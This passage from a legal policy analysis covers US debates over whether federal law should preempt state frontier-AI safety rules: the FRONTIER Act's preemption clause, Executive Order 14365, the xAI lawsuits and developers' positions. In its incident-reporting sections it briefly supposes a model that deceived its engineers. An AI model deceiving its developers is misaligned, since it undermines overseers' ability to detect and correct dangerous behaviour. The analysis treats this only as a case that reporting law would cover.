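The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting feedback and then introduced the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, on 23 July. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June clause, supported the new bill, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

Section 9 of the US House of Representatives text would forbid states and cities to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas. These are the disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, auditing and other outside checks related to catastrophic risk, and the reporting of safety incidents to government.

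States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers. They could also regulate the companies and people who use AI systems, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI. The table shows how the clause would apply to existing and proposed state rules, assuming the clause covers laws already enacted.

| State rule | Would section 9 displace it? |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports | Yes |
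| Incident reports | Yes |
| Illinois's annual audit | Yes |
| New York's registration of large developers | Probably |
| Protection of employees who report dangers | Probably not |
| California's training-data summaries | Only where they relate to catastrophic risk |
| Kill switches, which New York is considering | Probably not |
| A ban on releasing dangerous models | Probably not |

Surprisingly, section 9 would leave states free to impose the rules in the last two rows, a kill switch or a release ban, even though these are the most demanding kinds and it would forbid states to require a document. The reason is that neither rule is a disclosure, an outside check or an incident report. A developer would have no express preemption clause to rely on, but could still challenge either rule under ordinary conflict preemption, for example by arguing that it interferes with the Secretary of Commerce's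 power to suspend dangerous models.

Section 9 would also displace some state duties without replacing them. The established company in the earlier example, with $2 billion in annual revenue, would no longer need a framework or an audit under state law. It would have no federal duty in their place, because its spending is below the bill's threshold.

The gap is wider for incident reporting, because this part of section 9 covers "an AI model" of any size. If a state required the developer of a model trained with 5×10^25 operations to report stolen weights, the clause would probably block the rule, even though the federal reporting duty starts at 10^26 operations.

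### Does "new" include laws already enacted?

The bill doesn't define "new", and whether all three state statutes survive could depend on what the word means. It might mean obligations that a state creates after the FRONTIER Act becomes law. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would then survive, but New York's DIGIT could not add a reporting duty later. It might instead mean obligations beyond those that developers already have under federal or general law, in which case the bill would preempt the existing statutes too.

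The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* strongly supports the second reading, because it lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the kind of law the sponsors meant the clause to target. Illinois enacted the last of the three 17 days before the bill was introduced. A clause that spared all three would not do what the sponsors intended. The ban on enforcing state rules, as well as on adopting them, also supports this reading.

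So section 9 most likely applies to laws already enacted. But a sponsor's summary isn't part of the statute, and a state could reasonably argue in court that Congress could have left out the word "new" if it had wanted to displace every obligation in the three areas.

Illinois's audit requirement would be hard to classify even under the reading that favors the states. The legislature created the duty in 2026, but no developer has to obtain an audit until 2028. If the FRONTIER Act passed in 2027, a court would have to decide whether an obligation is "new" when the legislature enacts it or when it first binds someone. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new" or by adding a cutoff date.

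### When preemption would begin and end

The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no expiry date. Some accounts give a three-year limit, which comes from the June draft. The sponsors have since removed that limit and narrowed the subjects that preemption covers. Keith reports that at the panel on 1 December, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision in the "Frontier AI Act". His complaint about the length applies more strongly to preemption with no end date.

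Section 9 would take effect too early. It has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, months before several of the federal duties began. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, New York would immediately lose the power to enforce its incident deadline, but the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have until 28 August to set up the federal reporting system. Large developers would have until March 2028 to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor.

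For almost six months, a developer might not owe an ordinary incident report to any American authority. It would have to tell law enforcement about an imminent danger, but it would not have to report a model that had deceived its engineers and posed no immediate threat. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases. One sentence in section 9 would do that.

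### New York's deadline and Illinois's audit under each proposal

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would replace section 9's ban with a minimum standard and keep state laws that are more protective than the federal Act. She has not released the full text. The table shows how each proposal would probably affect New York's 72-hour incident deadline and Illinois's annual audit.

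| Proposal | New York's 72-hour deadline | Illinois's annual audit | How long preemption lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2025 | Blocked wherever the moratorium applied | Blocked wherever the moratorium applied | Ten years |
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Probably survives | Probably survives | Unclear |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Probably displaced by a 15-day deadline | Displaced by audits every six months | Three years, unless renewed |
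| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably displaced by a 72-hour deadline | Probably displaced by a narrower annual audit | Permanent |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Probably displaced | Probably survives, at least in part | Unclear until the text appears |

The June draft would have delayed reports to New York the most. Tech Times reports that the draft gave developers 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger, to report to both federal and state regulators. If a developer learned on a Monday that its model had deceived engineers in a dangerous way, New York's law would require a report by Thursday, while the draft would have allowed twelve more days.

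The FRONTIER Act would give developers the same 72 hours to report an incident as New York does, but New York might learn of the incident later than it would under its own law. The developer would report to the Under Secretary, and although the state's Attorney General could ask to receive such reports, the bill sets no deadline for passing them on.

A federal minimum standard would probably not preserve New York's reporting rule either, because the federal bill requires reports just as quickly and covers more incidents, including thefts of model weights that have not yet hurt anyone. New York could argue that reporting directly to its own regulator protects New Yorkers better than reporting to Washington. Any duties DIGIT added beyond federal law, such as a follow-up report after each incident, would be much more likely to survive.

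It is harder to predict whether Illinois's audit requirement would survive. If a court compared only the two annual audits, Illinois's would survive because it is broader. If the court compared the whole systems, including the federal assessment of very large developers' safeguards, the answer could depend on the company. The federal system looks more protective when applied to a very large developer, but Illinois's is plainly more protective when applied to the company with $2 billion in revenue, which would have no federal audit.

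Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide what counts as "more protective". Unless Trahan's text assigns that decision to someone, the courts will make it. A developer could sue to stop a state from enforcing its rule, or wait until the state seeks a penalty and then raise preemption as a defense. Courts could disagree for years over what qualifies.

Congress could instead give the decision to the Under Secretary, who would be quicker and know more about the technology but would serve an administration with its own views on state AI laws. A better solution would be to define "more protective" in the statute. A rule could qualify if it sets a shorter deadline, covers more incidents or companies, or requires a broader audit, and the statute could require courts to compare individual rules rather than whole statutes. Without such a definition, the state lawmakers' warning about litigation also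 applies to a federal minimum standard.

### The role left to state attorneys general

The FRONTIER Act would take away most of the states' power to write frontier safety rules but let them help enforce the federal ones. A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports, developers' summaries of risk from internal use, and the reports of auditors and licensed assessors. An attorney general who thought a company had redacted too much of an assessment could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions and would get a decision within 30 days.

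Attorneys general who opted in could also sue for up to $1 million for each day of a violation and ask a court to order the developer to comply. Where feasible, they would first have to notify the US Attorney General, who could join the case.

A federal lawsuit would take priority over a state's. Suppose New York's Attorney General sought $20 million from a developer that reported an incident 20 days late. If the US Attorney General then sued over the same report, New York's case would stop. It could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. A federal settlement for $500,000 might therefore end the matter, even if New York objected to the amount. The June draft contained a similar rule. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes that rule as letting the federal government freeze and override a state's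 lawsuit at any time.

The opt-in is also weak because it depends on regulations that the bill says the Under Secretary "may" write, but does not require. If the Under Secretary never writes them, the states could have nothing to opt in to. The right to opt in also belongs only to attorneys general, so DIGIT, the one state office with staff dedicated to the RAISE Act, would see the reports only if New York's Attorney General could share them.

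States would have no part in enforcing emergency orders, because only the US Attorney General could take a developer to court for refusing to suspend a dangerous model.

### The case for a ceiling

Supporters of replacing state law want companies to face one rule. MeriTalk reports that Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsors the FRONTIER Act, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would leave the US behind China. On frontier safety, there are so far three state laws with nearly identical definitions, so the burden for now is mostly extra filing.

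The argument would be stronger if more states passed different rules. Fiefia's Utah bill, which failed this year but which he plans to reintroduce, shows how that could happen. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill used the familiar 10^26 threshold and a $500 million revenue test, but added a child protection plan for large chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue. Section 9 would block the bill's requirements for safety plans and incident reports. It would probably leave the child protection plan and the right to sue in place, so developers still would not have a single set of rules.

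Matt Schruers, the technology trade group's president, told the December panel that the real question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach", and that preemption is not an end in itself. A federal law strict enough that no state wanted to exceed it would satisfy him. It would also be close to what Alan Butler, the privacy advocate on the same panel, asked Congress to write. The dispute over whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling is therefore partly about how strict that law will be.

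Expertise is a better reason for federal rules. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires scarce specialists and sometimes classified information, so it makes little sense for three state agencies to compete for the same few people. But a federal minimum standard would still let the Commerce Department hire those specialists, and the states could use its findings. The department would also need money for this work. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The FRONTIER Act has no such clause for its new Under Secretary and provides only for fees to cover the cost of registration.

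Some supporters also object to one state setting policy for the country. Developers rarely build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state can in effect regulate everyone, though voters in Ohio have no say in electing California's legislature. This is a serious objection to a state ban on releasing certain models, since a ban could keep a product from people elsewhere. It is much weaker against today's laws, because Ohioans lose little when a company publishes a safety document to satisfy California. Section 9 would displace the disclosure rules and probably leave the release bans, which is the opposite of what this objection supports.

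Even Fiefia accepts some of the case for national rules. He told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online. This division is close to the one in section 9, although his own bill would regulate catastrophic risk in Utah.

### The case for a floor

A federal minimum standard would let states keep trying things that Congress has not thought of or cannot agree on. CSIS finds that the states' most ambitious bills failed, while modest ones close to industry practice became law. It adds that these laws could now serve as a federal blueprint, and the federal bills support this. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft followed the passage of the Illinois bill, and the FRONTIER Act's annual audit requirement is worded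 almost the same as Illinois's.

State experimentation has not yet produced many results. The three state laws are almost identical, so they test few alternatives, and catastrophes are too rare to show which law prevents them. States can still learn whether qualified auditors exist, what an audit costs and whether it uncovers broken promises. A federal ceiling enacted in 2027 could cancel Illinois's audit requirement before anyone had carried out an audit.

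States have also moved faster, with three enacting frontier laws in just over nine months while Congress passed none. Obernolte himself called the federal process "frustratingly slow". Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who supports Obernolte's effort, said in September that he had yet to see a serious AI bill reach the House floor.

Once a federal law existed, an agency could update parts of it without Congress. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for frameworks at least once a year, which might be quicker than amending three state statutes. But the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage, not lower them. If cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to lower the thresholds, and the states might not be able to fill the gap in the meantime.

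The best argument for a federal minimum standard is that it protects against weak federal enforcement. A president who disliked the law could leave the Under Secretary's post empty or decline to sue anyone. The bill lets state attorneys general enforce the federal duties, which helps, but many of those duties depend on federal officials. A developer cannot file an incident report through a system that the Under Secretary never set up, and a state could hardly sue it for failing to do so. Under a minimum standard, a state with a stricter law could still enforce its own rules through its own agency.

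For reporting and audits, a federal minimum standard seems better than replacing state law. Developers face only modest extra work while state laws resemble one another, and a failure of federal enforcement would matter a great deal. The case for a minimum standard would weaken if states began to impose conflicting audit requirements or restrict which models a company may release.

### Before the new Congress

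The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena reports that on 17 September Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces of the original draft could be recombined in time for a floor vote in December. By early December, the House appears to have held neither a hearing nor a vote on the bill. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

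*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance her revision without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the changes. Besides setting a federal minimum standard, her revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

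The November elections improved her version's chances in the House, where Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173. A permanent ceiling now looks unlikely to pass there. Incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions, so even a popular bill could stall while committees dispute who handles it.

Passing a federal minimum standard will be harder in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats and most bills need 60 votes to end debate. The bill would therefore need at least four Republican votes. It would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which the Democrats are well short of. His administration has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a law that leaves every stricter state rule in place may not fit that description. A compromise might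 preempt state law in exchange for stronger federal duties, or restore the three-year limit.

Democrats also won six more governorships and took over the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. More states will probably be willing to pass their own frontier AI laws as a result, and more attorneys general would probably use the FRONTIER Act's opt-in if it became law. New York's reporting deadline takes effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress convenes.

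## Attempts to override state laws without Congress

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which tried to limit state AI laws using existing federal powers. A year later, frontier developers still face the same state rules. SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are still due to take effect in January. The clearest change was in Colorado, which rewrote a law on discrimination by AI systems while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, were challenging it in court.

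An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. A court can set a state law aside only if the law violates the Constitution or is preempted by a valid federal statute or regulation. The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gives agencies five tasks that might lead to such a ruling or put pressure on the states. It justifies the tasks with three complaints: fifty sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow, some states force ideological bias into AI models, and some regulate beyond their borders.

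### The order's five instruments

| Instrument | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Formed 9 January; now part of a larger task force |
| Commerce Department: list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
| Commerce Department: condition on broadband funding | 11 March 2026 | Apparently not issued |
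| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Deadline apparently not running yet |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): policy statement on deceptive AI | 11 March 2026 | Proposed 1 July; apparently not final |

The task force's job was to sue states whose AI laws conflict with the president's policy of minimal regulation. In each case it needs a constitutional argument or an existing federal rule, because a conflict with the president's policy is not itself a reason for a court to strike down a law. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline.

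In October 2026, the department merged the group into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its open cases and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The old group existed only to challenge state laws. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force also coordinates criminal cases, including those against foreign governments and fraudsters who misuse AI. It may therefore give less attention to state laws.

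The Commerce Department's list must include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The second category could cover the frontier laws. But Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) notes that the list would not invalidate any law. The Justice Department would still have to sue and win. Commerce had not published the list by 22 June, and there is no sign that it has since.

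The funding condition depends on the same list. The order tells Commerce to deny states with onerous AI laws any money from a $42.45 billion federal broadband program that is for purposes other than building networks, such as job training and telehealth. About $21 billion of the program's money remains, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026), although the administration is spending some of that on more construction.

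The legal theory is that the federal government can attach conditions to its grants. The main objection is that Congress has to authorize those conditions and state them clearly, and it did not make this broadband program depend on a state's AI laws. In 2025, Congress considered denying broadband money to states over their AI laws but did not. Commerce still had not issued the guidance by 30 September, and *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that senators from both parties were asking for it. New Hampshire alone was waiting for nearly $200 million.

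The order also directs every agency to consider a similar condition on its discretionary grants. A state that already has a conflicting law could receive the money if it agreed not to enforce the law during the grant period. If California signed such an agreement for a three-year grant, SB 53 would remain law, but a developer that violated its own framework might face no penalty.

The FCC's task is the most relevant to frontier developers, because the commission would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws. The day after Trump signed the order, FCC chair Brendan Carr said the commission would start this proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). The FCC's deadline under the order starts running only when Commerce publishes its list.

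The FCC's authority to preempt state AI laws is doubtful. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets it preempt state rules that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services. Earlier in 2025, the FCC had asked whether state AI laws do this and invited the public to "provide legal theories" for its power to preempt them, according to Regulatory Oversight. The request suggests that the FCC was unsure of its authority.

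California's Attorney General and 23 others objected in a letter of 18 December, arguing that Section 253 had never covered state oversight of decisions made by software, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*. Their argument is strong for frontier AI laws, since a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't stop anyone from selling phone or internet service. An FCC standard could still be useful without preemption, since California and New York might designate it under their deemed-compliance clauses.

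The FTC's proposed statement relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency would pursue companies that steer a model's outputs toward undisclosed goals, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). If a state required the maker of a hiring tool to adjust accurate scores without telling employers, then under the FTC's theory, obeying the state would mean deceiving customers, so federal law would override the state rule. The FTC (2026) describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

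TechFreedom objects in its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) that Section 5 contains no preemption clause and has long coexisted with state consumer laws. The International Center for Law & Economics knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. Even if the theory is right about Colorado, it doesn't apply to the frontier laws, which don't require a developer to change what its model tells users. If anything, they complement Section 5, since a company that publishes a framework and secretly ignores it may be deceiving its customers as well as violating SB 53.

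Besides these five tasks, the order called for a recommendation to Congress. The White House published it on 20 March 2026 as a four-page legislative framework covering preemption, child safety, copyright and liability, among other subjects. The framework has no legal force of its own, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) describes it as closer to a list of priorities than a concrete plan. According to Proskauer, the administration wanted Congress to enact it by the end of the year.

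### Whether the administration has named the frontier laws

The order names only one state law, Colorado's, which the FTC's announcement also uses as an example. The order does not mention SB 53, the only one of the three frontier laws that a governor had signed when Trump signed the order. There is no Commerce list, so the administration has apparently not classified any of the three as onerous.

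It has not exempted them either. The order protects state laws on child safety, data centers and the government's use of AI, but only from the preemption that the White House recommends to Congress. The Justice and Commerce Departments can still target laws on those subjects, and frontier safety is not a protected subject.

People close to the administration disagree about whether it should target transparency laws. In February, two Republican members of Congress complained to the Commerce Secretary about the RAISE Act and Colorado's law (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026). New York had not yet replaced the RAISE Act's stricter December text. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the order, wants federal law to distinguish protections such as transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

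### The lawsuits over Colorado's law and others

Colorado's 2024 law required companies that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending to prevent discrimination and make certain disclosures. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. xAI sued on 9 April. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI claimed that the law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

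The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on 24 April, arguing that the law violated equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional discrimination by race or sex but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The frontier laws contain no similar provisions, so this argument would not work against them.

No court ruled on the claims. Colorado's attorney general committed not to enforce the law for the time being, and on 14 May the governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes the new law as much narrower and focused on notices to consumers. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says the new law may leave the court with nothing to decide on some or all of xAI's claims.

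The lawsuit was probably not the main reason for the rewrite. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024, and his working group proposed a narrower version on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued. National Law Review attributes the rewrite partly to pressure from the Trump administration. The lawsuit may have made legislators hurry, but that doesn't show that xAI would have won.

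In August, the Justice Department also supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without becoming a party to the case.

A third xAI case involves a law more similar to the frontier laws. In December 2025, the company sued over California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. The trial court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI's appeal was pending in late April 2026. The refusal is modest evidence that AI disclosure laws can survive an early challenge, because it is not a final ruling and describing a dataset takes less judgment than assessing catastrophic risk.

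### Constitutional arguments against publishing a safety framework

#### Interstate commerce

A developer could sue under the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from interfering too much with interstate trade. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from farms that confine pigs too tightly, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The justices rejected the argument that a state law is almost always invalid if it in practice controls business elsewhere. A challenger can still win by showing that a law discriminates against out-of-state companies. It might also win by showing that the law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, but this is harder.

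After *Ross*, developers cannot overturn SB 53 just by arguing that they write one framework for the whole country and that California is therefore in effect regulating their business everywhere. SB 53 treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike, and publishing a document is a small burden compared with the disasters the law is meant to prevent.

xAI would have a particular problem with this argument in California. It complained that Colorado was regulating work done entirely outside the state, and Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* notes that the company had no office there. Its headquarters, however, are in Palo Alto, California.

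#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, but courts are more lenient when a state requires a business to disclose uncontroversial facts about its products. xAI argued that Colorado's disclosures did not qualify for this leniency because judging the risk of discrimination is "inherently subjective", according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*.

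A developer could make a similar argument about catastrophic risk. Whether a model gives a novice dangerous help with a nerve agent is partly a matter of judgment on which experts may disagree, unlike a plain fact such as the model's release date. California could reply that SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so a framework states the company's view and not the state's. A company's description of the procedures it follows is also factual.

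That reply might not be enough. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California considered a state law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. The companies could choose their own policies, but the court still found that X, Musk's social media company, would probably win its First Amendment challenge to the reporting requirement.

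If a court applied its strictest test to SB 53, California would have to show that the law serves a compelling purpose and restricts speech no more than necessary. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling purpose. California would find it harder to justify making developers publish their frameworks instead of sending them to a regulator in confidence, as the EU's Code of Practice allows. It could argue that publication lets outside researchers find weaknesses and lets customers and employees see whether a company keeps its promises.

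The compelled-speech argument is therefore the most serious of these. It is weaker against incident reports, which are confidential and mostly factual. If a court struck down only the duty to publish a framework, the duty to report incidents would probably survive.

#### Vagueness and conflict with federal policy

xAI's vagueness claim could have some force against the frontier laws because they leave "loss of control" undefined, though the injury requirement limits the problem. Developers also write their own frameworks, so they can hardly complain that they don't know what their own commitments mean.

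The argument that state laws conflict with federal policy is the weakest, because the order does not identify any federal statute or regulation that a duty to publish a framework would contradict or obstruct. Testing agreements and other voluntary federal programs don't create a conflict either, because a developer can take part in them and still publish a framework. The argument would be much stronger if Congress passed a law on the subject.

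### The effect on how many rules developers face

The number of state frontier laws has grown from one to three since Trump signed the order. Colorado replaced its AI law while under pressure from the administration, but companies that sell there still have duties under the new law, albeit lighter ones than they would have had under the old law.

Executive pressure may have done more to prevent new laws than to remove existing ones. Axios reported in April that the White House was calling legislators in Republican-led states to seek changes to AI bills it disliked. The effect is hard to measure because many bills fail for other reasons. The threat to broadband money could also discourage a state from legislating, even if Commerce never carries it out.

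Colorado was an unusually easy target because its governor had wanted to change the law from the beginning, whereas the governors of California and New York support their frontier laws.

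## What developers ask for when they call for one standard

AI companies and their trade groups often say they want one national standard, but they mean different things. Some want federal duties to replace state ones. Others want Congress to suspend state laws before it has written a replacement. In 2025, OpenAI wanted California to accept commitments made under other regimes.

Letters, endorsements and donations are good evidence of what a company prefers, but little evidence of what a rule costs or whether it improves safety. A company that dislikes a rule has a reason to exaggerate its burden, while one that supports it may already comply and want its rivals to bear the same expense, whether or not the rule prevents any harm.

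### OpenAI's changing requests

On 11 August 2025, seven weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs sent him a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had already committed to working with the center.

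This would have removed much of SB 53's effect. A testing agreement doesn't require a developer to publish a framework, and the Code lets signatories keep most of their compliance documents confidential. If the developer in the earlier example, which promised thirty days of testing and stopped after ten, had a federal testing agreement, California's Attorney General could not have enforced SB 53 against it. Read literally, the letter would also have protected a company that signed the Code and then broke it, although legislators could have fixed that by requiring compliance as well as a signature.

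Lehane's best argument was that federal agencies can run tests that states cannot, because those tests need national security expertise and access to sensitive information, but SB 53 doesn't ask California to test models. OpenAI (2025) also warned that some of the roughly 1,000 bills then in state legislatures could create a patchwork. No patchwork has formed on frontier safety so far. California accepted only federal standards, and only for incident reporting.

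By June 2026 OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt the states' rules, an approach that its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism". The proposed federal law would build on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, with public frameworks, annual audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It would also preempt state laws on the same risks. Khan (2026) points out that the paper appeared a day after the White House's executive order, in the week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The timing suggests that the proposal is an opening position in a negotiation.

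The blueprint would also require the federal center to evaluate the most capable models before release, once the center has the staff and equipment. The center could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline rule would protect companies from a slow agency, but it would also let Congress weaken the evaluation requirement by underfunding the center.

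OpenAI became more welcoming to state laws over the summer. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) urged states to copy one another's core provisions and warned of "policy creep" if they added others. Eight weeks later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national rules before Congress adjourned and encouraged states to "raise the bar" in the meantime. The September post doesn't mention preemption, but it presents the June blueprint, which includes preemption, as the path to a federal law.

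### Anthropic's conditions for preemption

Anthropic also prefers federal rules, but it now wants Congress to enact more than it once did before displacing state law. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium. He suggested that states adopt narrow disclosure rules that a later federal standard would replace, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* (2025).

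Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), from July, proposes requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards under federal, state or international law. It doesn't mention preemption. In September the company endorsed SB 53. It would have preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations" but did not want to wait for the federal government to act (Anthropic, 2025). Amodei told KQED that he had "mixed feelings" about California's previous AI safety bill, which Newsom vetoed, because its precise tests could quickly have become out of date.

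Anthropic's current position, set out in a framework published in June (Anthropic, 2026), is that Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, Anthropic argues, federal law should displace only state rules on the specific functions it covers, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and complying with the federal law should not protect a company from liability under other state laws. Anthropic also calls for a way to block or deter dangerous releases, a power that OpenAI's blueprint would deny the federal center.

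Anthropic's conditions compare a federal law with its own proposals rather than with the state laws it would replace. The framework would give developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A federal law could meet Anthropic's conditions and still allow slower reporting than those two states do. However, the framework is stricter than all three state laws on stolen model weights, because it would require a report even if nobody was injured.

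Anthropic has since turned its framework into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) finds that the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, nearly the same three areas that the FRONTIER Act covers. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe.

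Anthropic is also pushing states to go beyond the transparency laws of 2025. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state governments, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting are no longer enough for the most powerful systems. The two efforts are compatible if the company wants strict state laws until Congress passes a strict federal one. But Anthropic's federal bill could later override a state law passed on the company's advice.

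### Trade groups, investors and other developers

In January 2026, a coalition of organizations asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while it developed a lasting national framework (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). The request did not depend on Congress enacting federal safety duties first, so the pause, like the moratorium of 2025, could leave developers with no frontier safety duties in the US.

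CCIA, the technology trade group, wants a standard that companies can follow in all fifty states, but it is less clear what that standard should require. Before the December panel, Broadband Breakfast asked whether the industry would accept audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protections in exchange for preemption. Keith reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a good example of conflicting rules at the panel. He cited laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can collect or keep to do so, but the three frontier laws contain no such conflict.

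CCIA also opposes individual state bills. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Two other trade groups, CTA and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against SB 53, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. At that point, no other state had enacted a frontier law that SB 53 could conflict with.

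The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has pursued a national framework through elections. In August 2025 it launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes the network's goal as light-touch federal regulation.

xAI has gone to court instead. Its lawsuits against Colorado and California did not seek federal duties in place of the state laws, and they are only indirect evidence of what the company thinks of SB 53.

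Before SB 53 became law, Anthropic noted in its endorsement of the bill that Google DeepMind and Microsoft had already adopted safety policies similar to its own. This suggests they could write such a policy without much difficulty, though it doesn't show that they wanted a state to be able to fine them for breaking it.

### What would replace state law

The table classifies the main requests by what they would do to the states' frontier laws.

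| Request | Effect on state frontier laws | What developers would owe instead | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's letter, August 2025 | Remain, but commitments elsewhere satisfy them | Whatever the Code or the federal agreement requires | Accept another regime's compliance |
| Coalition letter, January 2026 | Suspended for a limited period, if covered | No new federal duties during that period | Replace with nothing for a period |
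| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Displaced | Federal frameworks, audits, reports and evaluations | Replace with federal duties |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Remain unless federal law is strong enough, then displaced where the two overlap | Federal frameworks, risk reports, outside evaluations and incident reports | Floor if federal law is weak, partial replacement if it is strong |
| CCIA's call for one standard | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on the federal law |

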